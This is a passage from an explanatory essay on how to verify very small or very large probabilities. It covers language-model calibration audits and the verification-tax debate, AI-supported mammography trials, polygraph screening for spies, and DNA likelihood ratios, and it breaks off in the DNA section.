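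An occurrence ratio can be close to 1 even when the small probabilities are wrong, because the larger ones can dominate the sum of the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 cases a 60% chance of a record and another 100,000 cases a 0.01% chance. The probabilities add up to 610. If the 60% forecasts are right and the true chance in the other cases is 0.03%, about 630 records will occur. The ratio is then 630/610, or about 1.03, even though the small probabilities are too low by a factor of three.

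Small probabilities therefore need their own bin. Weather archives contain plenty of cases with a tiny chance of a record, but a raw ensemble of 50 runs cannot give a probability such as 0.1%, because its probabilities go up in steps of 2%. Its 0% means only that no run reached the threshold. Even if the runs were random draws from the true distribution, that would be compatible with a chance of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. A figure as small as 0.1% has to come from a curve fitted to the runs, so it depends on the curve's shape.

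## Auditing language models that are rarely wrong

Weather forecasters can check their predictions by waiting to see the weather, but anyone who audits a language model needs somebody who knows the subject to work out the right answer to each question. Auditors call these answers labels, and a benchmark is a set of questions that already has them. One of the most widely used benchmarks is MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from law to high-school mathematics.

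A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and auditors can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, rescaled them to add up to 1 and treated the largest as the model's confidence in its answer. The three models tested on MMLU date from 2024 and 2025 and had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Their confidence exceeded 99% on 77% to 92% of answers.

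Qwen3-Next-80B gave more than 99% confidence to 86% of its answers, or about 12,000, but got 16.5% of all questions wrong. Even if every less confident answer was wrong, about 350 of those 12,000 must have been wrong too. Their error rate was therefore at least about 3%, when the model's confidence implied less than 1%.

### Expected calibration error

Auditors usually summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. To estimate it, the auditor sorts the answers into bins, as for a reliability diagram, and computes

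ECE ≈ Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 99% and gets 95% of them right, and gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points.

Miscalibration at extreme probabilities barely raises the expected calibration error (ECE). A model that gives every answer 99.9% confidence but is right 99% of the time is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies, yet its ECE is only 0.9 percentage points.

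### The verification tax

Wang asks how precisely one can estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) from m labelled answers when the model's error rate is ε. The result depends on how smoothly miscalibration varies with confidence. Wang assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by at most L points when confidence changes by one point. With L = 1, a model that is 3 points overconfident at 90% confidence can be at most 8 points overconfident at 95%.

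Binning causes two kinds of error. Wide bins mix confidence levels with different gaps, which with B bins causes an error of up to about L/B. Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance adds an error of about √(εB/m). The two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and the error is then about

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang proves that no other method does much better in the worst case, and calls this quantity the verification floor. For MMLU, with L = 1 and an error rate of 15%, the best number of bins is about 45 and the floor is 2.2 percentage points. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has a floor of 13.6 points at an error rate of 50%. A developer who cut a model's ECE from 15 points to 5 could not reliably show the improvement on a benchmark that small.

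These floors are rough because the theorem shows how the error shrinks as m grows but leaves the constant factor unknown, and Wang sets it to 1.

Wang also mistakenly applies the floors to differences in accuracy. On MMLU's 1,534 professional law questions, one model scored 72% and two others scored 68%. Wang classes this gap as noise because it is smaller than a calibration floor of 17.5 points. But accuracy is much easier to measure than calibration, and Wang's own formula for accuracy gives a floor of 2.3 points. The claim that 77% of such comparisons between models are noise therefore has little support.

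### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang's main finding is that better models are harder to audit, which holds when the floor is measured relative to the error rate. In absolute terms the formula implies the opposite, because with a fixed number of labels the floor falls as the error rate falls. The table assumes L = 1 and sets all unknown constants to 1.

| Error rate ε | Floor on 14,042 questions | Floor as a share of ε | Labels to detect a gap of ε | Labels to estimate the ECE to within ε |
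|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.2 points | 15% | 7 | 44 |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 31% | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.9 points | 89% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 415% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Estimating the expected calibration error (ECE) to within one percentage point takes about 150,000 labels at an error rate of 15% but only 10,000 at 1%, so better models are easier to audit to a fixed margin. But a one-point margin is useless for a model that errs once in a thousand answers, because it covers everything from no failures to eleven times the expected number. An auditor who needs to know the failure rate to within a factor of two or so will find better models harder to audit.

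As the error rate ε falls, the number of labels an audit needs grows at a rate that depends on the task. Detecting a gap as large as the error rate takes on the order of 1/ε labels. With fewer labels, the auditor expects to see less than one error, so a sample without errors is weak evidence, as the rule of three implies. Estimating the ECE to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Wang uses the phrase "meaningful verification" for both tasks, giving the number of labels as 1/ε in one theorem and 1/ε² in the introduction. The 1/ε figure is also a minimum. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with the usual risks of error, took about 8,000 forecasts in the earlier calculation, while 1/ε would give only 1,000.

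Checking a single stated probability is easier than estimating ECE. The model discussed earlier gives every answer 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time. Its ECE of 0.9 points on MMLU is no larger than the floor, so by Wang's rule an auditor could not tell it from a calibrated model. But its stated confidence implies 14 errors on the whole benchmark and it makes about 140, so counting the errors shows that it is overconfident.

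The floor is also too pessimistic for models that are overconfident at every level. Their ECE is their average confidence minus their accuracy, and both are easy to measure. Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 96% on MMLU, an accuracy of 84% and an ECE of 11.8 points. Wang's 95% interval for that ECE runs from 11.3 to 12.4 points, so the margin of error is less than a quarter of the model's supposed floor of 2.5 points. The slow rate applies to models that are overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, and in Wang's simulations it appeared only as the number of switches between the two grew. Detecting gross overconfidence therefore takes fewer known outcomes than confirming that a model is nearly calibrated.

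Wang also claims that every leading model is already too good for ordinary benchmarks to verify, but this rests on the unrealistic assumption that a model's error rate is one divided by the square root of its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Under that assumption, a model with 405 billion parameters would make fewer than two errors per million questions, but Wang measured 16 errors per hundred for Llama-3.1-405B.

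The audit needs so many labels partly because it uses the ECE. The general test by Hu and colleagues instead measures how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated, and it needs about 1/δ² labels to detect an error of δ. They prove that detecting an error of δ in several versions of the ECE takes at least about 1/δ^2.5 labels. For an error of one percentage point, that is roughly 100,000 labels instead of 10,000.

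Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that splits the answers into two bins at a confidence cut-off, squares the difference between the total confidence and the number of right answers in each bin, and averages the result over all cut-offs. Unlike the ECE, it is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. But only one cut-off in a hundred is above 99%, so it too gives little weight to calibration in that range.

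### Choosing which answers to label

Running a model costs much less than labelling its answers. An auditor can therefore run it on many questions and use its confidence in each answer to choose which answers to label. Wang describes a procedure that uses half the labels at evenly spaced confidence levels, to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each. It uses the other half at the levels where the direction of the error is clear, because there the auditor can average the gaps between confidence and accuracy without worrying about their sign.

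According to Wang, this cuts the error to about √(ε/m), regardless of L. With 10,000 labels, an error rate of 16% and L = 2.5, the formulas give an error of 0.4 points instead of 3.4. This is about 8.5 times smaller, although the paper reports a fivefold improvement.

However, the proof wrongly assumes that a smooth miscalibration curve can't stay close to zero over a wide range of confidence. Smoothness only limits how fast the curve can change, and for a nearly calibrated model the curve is close to zero everywhere. The first half of the labels may then not reveal the direction of the miscalibration at any confidence level. Wang's experiment on MMLU doesn't show that the procedure works for such models. Its error with 2,000 labels was only 0.8 to 0.9 points, but all three models were overconfident by 12 points or more, which made the direction easy to detect.

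Choosing which answers to label doesn't remove the detection limit either. Each label still shows only whether one answer was right, so checking a failure rate of one in a thousand still takes thousands of labels. But the auditor can use all of them on answers at the confidence level being checked. If 5% of a model's answers have a confidence of 99.9%, labelling only those takes a twentieth as many labels as labelling random answers until enough of them turn up.

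Methods already in use have more modest aims. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts a rule from survey sampling that takes more items from groups where the results vary more. With 70 labels, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, about the same improvement as increasing the random sample to 97 labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computing needed to choose the items and adds a running estimate of how accurate the audit is.

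Both methods estimate a model's average performance, and the survey rule would hinder an audit of extreme probabilities. Answers that are right 99.9% of the time hardly vary in correctness, so the rule would give each one about a fourteenth of the labelling effort it gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

### Why an audit needs some labels

Auditors would save the most by using no labels. They could instead ask the model to assess itself, compare its repeated answers to the same question, or have a second model judge its answers. Wang proves that no method without labels can guarantee a good estimate of calibration.

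Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of 10,000 answers. In one possible world, 9,900 of the answers are right and the ECE is zero. In another, every answer is wrong and the ECE is 99 points. The questions, the answers, the stated confidence and the model's internal workings are identical in both worlds, so a method that uses nothing else must return the same estimate in both. An estimate of zero is 99 points off in the second world. The safest estimate is 49.5, which is 49.5 points off in both, and examining a million more answers does not help. (Wang's version of the second world has the model right 100 points more often than it states, which is impossible for a confident model, but the argument needs only two worlds that look the same.)

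This is a worst-case result. Nobody believes that a model that does well on university examinations gets every similar question wrong, and an auditor who can rule out that possibility may learn a good deal without new labels. But the theorem means that any conclusion drawn without labels depends on an assumption about the world that the model's outputs can't prove.

Wang goes further and writes that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information" about calibration. As evidence, Wang reports that for most pairs of model and benchmark, a model's confidence did not correlate significantly with the size of its calibration gap. But the test compares bins, not individual answers, and some of the reported results are consistent with a test on only three bins, which would be too few to detect most real relationships.

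A second model acting as judge can be useful once the auditor has some labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats such a judge like an imperfect medical screening test. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the model's accuracy is a, then

share of answers accepted = a × s + (1 − a) × f

The auditor estimates s and f from a labelled sample and solves for a. This can work well for a model that is right 80% of the time, but it fails at extreme probabilities. Suppose the judge accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept 98.9% of answers from a model that is right 99.9% of the time and 98.1% from one that is right 99% of the time. An error of half a point in s then shifts the estimated accuracy by about half a point, which is five times the 0.1% failure rate the auditor is trying to check. Measuring s to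 within a tenth of a point would take about 38,000 labelled answers, more than a direct check of the model would need.

### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct a model's confidence without labels by making one strong assumption, that a second, possibly weaker model (the reference) is well calibrated. Two predictors that contradict each other can't both be calibrated, a principle also used in the logical checks on forecasts discussed later. If the reference is calibrated, any contradiction therefore means that the other model is miscalibrated.

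In their example, a strong predictor gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of doubling in value and the other half a 70% chance. The reference gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments will double, but the strong predictor's forecasts average only 40%. The method makes the smallest change to these forecasts that removes the contradiction. Under the Brier score, this means adding ten percentage points to each forecast, which gives 20% and 80%. The corrected forecasts average 50% and still separate good investments from bad ones, which the reference can't do.

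If half of the investments double, the average Brier score improves by exactly 0.01, regardless of which ones they are. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the correction guarantees an improvement in every world where the reference is calibrated, as long as the two predictors contradict each other, and that no correction can guarantee one otherwise. Assuming that the reference is calibrated avoids Wang's theorem by excluding the worlds in which the reference is wrong.

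If the assumption is false, the correction can make the score worse. In the same example, the correction breaks even if 45% of the investments double, and it worsens the score by 0.01 if only 40% do. Kong and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an imperfect reference, but it is weaker and shrinks with the square root of the reference's calibration error.

A language model's base model is a natural candidate for the reference. Developers first train the base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting instruct model usually answers more questions correctly but is more overconfident. Kong and colleagues used base models to correct their instruct versions in three families of small models, each with about eight billion parameters. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions from which researchers have removed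 errors. The last column shows the ECE after temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all confidences by a single factor, here fitted to 1,531 labelled questions.

| Model family | Base model | Instruct model | Instruct model, corrected without labels | Instruct model, corrected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
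| Ministral 3 | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The correction cut the ECE by 47% to 87% and left accuracy almost unchanged. It did better than using 1,531 labels for two of the families, but much worse for Llama. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the Llama base model, which gave unusually many low-confidence answers and so provided less information. They also tried a perfectly calibrated but uninformative reference, which gave every option the same probability, with the options in random order. It reduced Qwen's ECE only from 12.7 to 11.5 points. A useful reference therefore has to be informative about the subject as well as calibrated.

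An auditor can test part of the assumption with a few labels. Kong and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes and found the smallest size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of samples. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, 50 to 200 labels were enough. The ninth, Ministral on a common-sense test, needed 750 labels because the two models' ECEs were only 3.4 points apart.

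Those labels show only that the reference is better calibrated on average, and an audit of extreme probabilities requires much more than that. The method rounds confidence to the nearest percentage point before correcting it, so it treats 99.6% and 99.99% alike. And if the reference assigns 99.9% confidence to some answers, supporting that figure still requires about 3,000 such answers with no mistakes.

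## AI in breast cancer screening

Someone who audits a language model can pay an expert to check any answer, but in breast cancer screening nobody can check most of the answers when they are given. Radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either recall the woman for further tests or tell her they found nothing suspicious. The tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but if the radiologists miss a cancer, the mistake may not be discovered for years.

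In most European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. Some programmes therefore use AI, which gives each mammogram a score that rises with the suspicion of cancer. Most women screened are healthy and most scores are low, so its usual output is in effect a near-certain forecast that the woman has no cancer.

### What a flag means when cancer is rare

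Suppose 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. A test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the women with cancer, and a specificity of 97%, meaning it clears 97% of the women without. Among 10,000 women, 60 have cancer and the test flags 54 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,940 healthy women, or about 298. The test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer, is therefore 54 out of 352, or about 15%.

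The same result follows from the likelihood ratio. A flag is 0.90/0.03 = 30 times more probable for a woman with cancer than for one without. Before the test the odds of cancer are 6 to 994, and multiplying them by 30 gives 180 to 994, or about 15%. If only 1 woman in 10,000 had cancer, the same flag would mean a chance of about 0.3%. In a million women, the test would flag 90 of the 100 with cancer and about 30,000 healthy ones. (Mistaking the 90% for the 15% is the prosecutor's fallacy, which matters for DNA evidence.)

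In the first example, six of the 9,648 women the test clears have cancer, so it is correct for about 99.94% of them. The test also finds nine in ten cancers, but its 298 false alarms bring its overall accuracy down to 97%. That is lower than the accuracy of a rule that calls every woman healthy, which is right 99.4% of the time but finds no cancers.

About 1 in 1,600 of the women the test clears have cancer, compared with 1 in 167 of all women. Confirming the lower rate requires finding the six women whose cancers the test missed.

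### Verification bias

Only recalled women get the further tests, including a biopsy if necessary, that establish whether they have cancer. This causes verification bias, the distortion that arises when people check outcomes only for the cases a system flagged. Suppose a worse test finds 30 of the 60 cancers instead of 54. The biopsy records would show no missed cancers for either test, so sensitivity, the share of cancers a test finds, would appear to be 100% for both.

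Because the positive predictive value concerns only recalled women, auditors can check a forecast of 15% within weeks, which they cannot do for a forecast of 0.06%.

Old records also make some of an AI's correct warnings look like false alarms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that if the AI flags an old mammogram that radiologists had cleared, nobody followed up the suspicion at the time. In a British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 25% of the mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds (an interval cancer). It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases. Without the later diagnoses, these flags would all have counted as errors.

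Showing that a flag was a false alarm takes even longer. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* included mammograms with high AI scores from women who did not have cancer. It counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and the results for the first 80,000 women. After each mammogram, software randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave it a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read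 mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. These radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious areas. They made every recall decision themselves.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

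Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 41 more cancers, and 1.5% of women in each group were recalled unnecessarily. The difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), but it was significant in the full trial of about 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the final rates as 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without (p = 0.002).

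Randomisation avoids part of the verification bias. Because the women were assigned at random, the two large groups should have contained nearly the same number of cancers. If radiologists found more in one group, they probably missed fewer there. The researchers could therefore check the trial's safety early, without knowing how many cancers were missed. They had decided that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was 3 per 1,000 or lower, and they had the count of detected cancers within eight weeks of enrolling the 80,000th woman.

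A comparison of two groups does not show how often a low score is wrong, however. For that, Lång and colleagues break down the AI group by score:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The AI clearly separates high risk from low. But the rate of 1 in 5,100 is based on six cancers, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 14,000. The 1 in 5,100 figure also includes only cancers found at screening, by a single radiologist who knew the score was low.

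### Waiting for interval cancers

Cancer registries supply many of the missing outcomes. A missed cancer usually grows until it causes symptoms and a doctor diagnoses it, and the diagnosis goes into a registry that researchers can match with the screening records. Sweden's national breast cancer register contains nearly all new diagnoses, 98.5% of them within a year, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Because reports arrive late, Lång and colleagues could not rely on registry data alone for their early count, so they also reviewed the patient records of every recalled woman.

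The main outcome of MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, defined as cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The last woman joined the trial in December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

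The trial doesn't establish that AI support leads to fewer missed cancers, despite the university's headline. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does show that AI support is not much worse, because 18% is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Even this result required 106,000 women and more than three years, because the whole trial produced only 175 interval cancers.

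As with weather models, the software may also have changed by the time the outcomes are known. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run new versions on images from women whose outcomes they already know. This would test a new version's scores, but not how radiologists respond to them.

Some interval cancers start or become visible only after the screening, so an interval cancer does not always mean that the readers made a mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. In 82 cases the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight, and in 37 they judged that the first readers might have missed it. A longer follow-up would reveal more slow-growing cancers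 that the readers had missed, but it would also add more cancers that were not there at the screening.

### If AI cleared scans alone

Programmes would save the most work if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms. In two large studies, radiologists had read every mammogram, so the researchers could estimate how many cancers this would miss.

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran an AI on just over a million mammograms taken in Norway between 2004 and 2021. Among the lowest-scoring mammograms, they counted the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and the interval cancers, nearly all of which were diagnosed within two years. The rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

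| Share cleared by AI | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Rate, screening only | Rate, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 | 342 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Lowest 70% | 107 | 625 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 970 |
| Lowest 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 600 |

Verification bias gets worse at more extreme probabilities. Counting the cancers found during two years of follow-up raises the measured cancer rate among cleared mammograms nearly fourfold when the AI clears 90% of mammograms, but seventeenfold when it clears only the safest half. If the AI had stated a 99.99% chance of no cancer for each of the 509,000 mammograms in that half, about 51 cancers would be expected. The screening records contain 21, so the AI would have looked too cautious. After two years the count is 363, about seven times the expected number.

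The number of failures among the 363 depends on what the AI was forecasting. All of them count if it was forecasting whether a doctor would diagnose cancer within two years, but many of the interval cancers don't if it was forecasting whether the mammogram showed signs of cancer. Even if only about three in ten interval cancers had been visible on the mammogram, as in the Swiss review, there would be roughly 130 failures in total, still more than twice the number implied.

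Cancers found at screening matter more than interval cancers in deciding whether to let AI clear mammograms alone. The radiologists had missed the interval cancers too, so leaving out the radiologists would not have changed those outcomes. If AI had cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of mammograms, the programme would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers it found, and its sensitivity would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. Not all of the 107 were subtle, since both radiologists had independently rated the mammogram as suspicious in 12 cases.

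Eisemann and colleagues studied AI in everyday use at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. The AI tagged 262,055 of 461,818 mammograms as normal. Radiologists also read these, recalled 3,067 of the women and found 45 cancers, or 1 per 5,800 tagged mammograms. The researchers then modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, because the AI also warned radiologists when they were about to clear a highly suspicious mammogram. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The modelled results do not include a total for missed cancers because the study did not yet have data on interval cancers.

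The 45 cancers may also be an undercount because the AI's tag can affect how carefully radiologists check a mammogram. Radiologists who used the AI software could see the tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag. Among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found cancer in 1 in 7,700 when at least one of the two readers used the software, and in 1 in 4,300 when neither did. The difference could be due to chance, or to radiologists choosing when to use the software. But less careful reading would also produce it, and would make the AI's near-certain negatives look more accurate than they are.

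### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A biopsy can confirm a cancer that would never have caused symptoms during the woman's lifetime. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. It counts as a success in the screening statistics, although the woman gets treatment she did not need. Nobody can identify the individual cases, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and so never learn how it would have progressed untreated.

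Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and may never do so. Radiologists seem to find many more of them with AI. In the first MASAI analysis, they found 60 with AI and 38 without, which accounts for 22 of the 41 extra cancers. In the German study, they found 0.8 in situ cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 1.4 with it, while the rate for invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2.

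An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers in the full Swedish trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel considers a sign of real benefit. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

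Overdiagnosis can also inflate the trial's most impressive result, its gain in sensitivity. Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers in the total. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared later. If the extra 1.4 were all harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to about 76%. But most of them may be cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway. Lång and colleagues expect later rounds to help settle this. If AI is mainly finding cancers early, the detection rate should fall back after the first round.

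Whether a system is calibrated depends on which outcome its probabilities refer to. In the first MASAI analysis, 28% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. A system that gave each of them a 28% chance would be calibrated for the result of a biopsy, but it could greatly overstate each woman's chance of having a cancer that would harm her.

### Moving a tool to another population

A probability that is right in one population can be wrong in another, even if the tool detects cancer equally well in both. In the example at the start, a flag means a 15% chance of cancer where 6 women in 1,000 have it. If a clinic uses the tool where the figure is 3 in 1,000 and still reports 15%, it will overstate the risk, because the correct figure is 8%. Where the figure is 1 in 10,000, it will overstate the risk fiftyfold. The correction is

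new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer in the new population / odds of cancer in the old one)

When the probability of cancer is very small, it rises almost in proportion to how common cancer is in the population. If cancer is twice as common in the new population as in the one used to calibrate the tool, a cleared woman's risk is about twice the tool's estimate.

The base rate varies even within one programme. In the German control group, radiologists found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women at a first screening and 5.2 at later ones. If a tool were calibrated on all these women together, without data on who was attending for the first time, its risk estimates would be too low for women at their first screening and slightly too high for everyone else.

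The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. The Norwegian AI was somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy cases on mammograms from some manufacturers' machines. In Sweden, the AI's developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. In the trial, only 7% of the women scored 10, and 76% scored 1 to 7 instead of 70%.

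Developers adjust their AI tools locally. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each screening centre to choose the threshold that suited that centre's recall rate. That is plenty for setting a recall rate, which doesn't require knowing which women had cancer. But at 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 cases contain only about 60 cancers, and perhaps half a dozen of those would be among the women the tool clears. A clinic therefore can't quickly learn how often the tool is wrong when it clears a woman.

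### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In security screening, the missing outcomes may never arrive. Some US agencies test their employees with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while the person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report from the US National Academies, considers 10,000 employees of whom 10 are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The report considers this better than real polygraph tests can achieve. An agency can set the test to catch most spies or to raise few false alarms:

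| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the second setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that passed everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. An employee who passes the test still has a 0.08% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% before the test. With the first setting, a spy is far more likely to fail, but only 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy.

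The polygraph looks much better in criminal investigations because the base rate of lying is higher. The National Research Council calculates that, for a somewhat less accurate test, 81% of those who fail are lying if half of the people tested are lying, but only 0.4% are if 1 in 1,000 is lying.

In breast screening, doctors can follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, and most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. Outcomes are harder to learn when an agency uses a polygraph to screen employees for spies, because there is no more accurate follow-up test and a spy who passes will try to stay hidden. If 9,959 employees pass and nobody ever catches a spy among them, there may have been no spies, or they may have gone undetected. The agency also learns little from employees who fail, because if it dismisses them, it never finds out what they would have done. The same problem arises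 when a guardrail blocks an AI agent's action.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with mock crimes, in which they know who is lying. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, most of them staged. A volunteer who lies about a staged theft has little at stake and has not trained to beat the test, as a spy might. Field studies use real cases, but researchers often have no independent knowledge of who was lying, and sometimes the polygraph test influenced the outcome they later used to judge it. The council concluded that both kinds of study almost certainly overstate the polygraph's accuracy in practice.

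The base rate is uncertain too. At the time of the report, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Ten times as many might have gone uncaught, and no number of passed polygraph tests could have ruled that out.

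## DNA evidence with odds of billions to one

A forensic laboratory can test its DNA software by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the software links the right people to the mixture. But for a good sample from one person, the software may report that the evidence is 10²⁸ times more probable if the suspect left it than if a stranger did. No laboratory can run enough tests to check such a number directly.

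### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where people's DNA differs in length. Everyone has two variants at each locus, one from each parent. A machine plots the variants in a sample as peaks, and taller peaks mean more DNA. If three people have touched a door handle, their peaks overlap. A variant from someone who left little DNA may not appear, and copying the DNA for analysis adds small false peaks next to the real ones.

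Programs such as STRmix deal with this by weighing up the combinations of genotypes the contributors might have. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give the general formula:

likelihood ratio = Σ wⱼ Pr(Sⱼ | H₁) / Σ wⱼ Pr(Sⱼ | H₂)

Here Sⱼ is one possible set of genotypes, and its weight wⱼ is the probability of the observed peaks if the contributors had those genotypes. H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. STRmix finds the weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search through genotypes, amounts of DNA and other settings. The search spends most of its time on the combinations that best explain the peaks.

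The University of Washington's *False donors and Importance sampling* gives a teaching example with one locus and one contributor. The sample shows only variant a, which makes up 2% of the variants in the population. The contributor may have two copies of a, or one copy of a and one of another variant that failed to appear. The weights below are scaled to add up to 1, which doesn't affect the ratios.

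| Genotype | Share of population | Weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a | 0.04% | 0.7 | 58 |
| One a and another variant | 3.92% | 0.3 | 25 |
| Two other variants | 96.04% | 0 | 0 |

The average weight in the population is 0.0004 × 0.7 + 0.0392 × 0.3, or about 0.012. Each genotype's likelihood ratio is its weight divided by this average. The programs treat loci as independent, so in a simple case the ratios multiply. For example, 20 loci with a ratio of 25 each give a combined ratio of about 10²⁸.

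### Prior odds and the prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio doesn't say how probable it is that the suspect left the DNA. For that, a juror has to multiply it by the prior odds, which depend on everything else in the case, just as a flag on a mammogram multiplied the odds of cancer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

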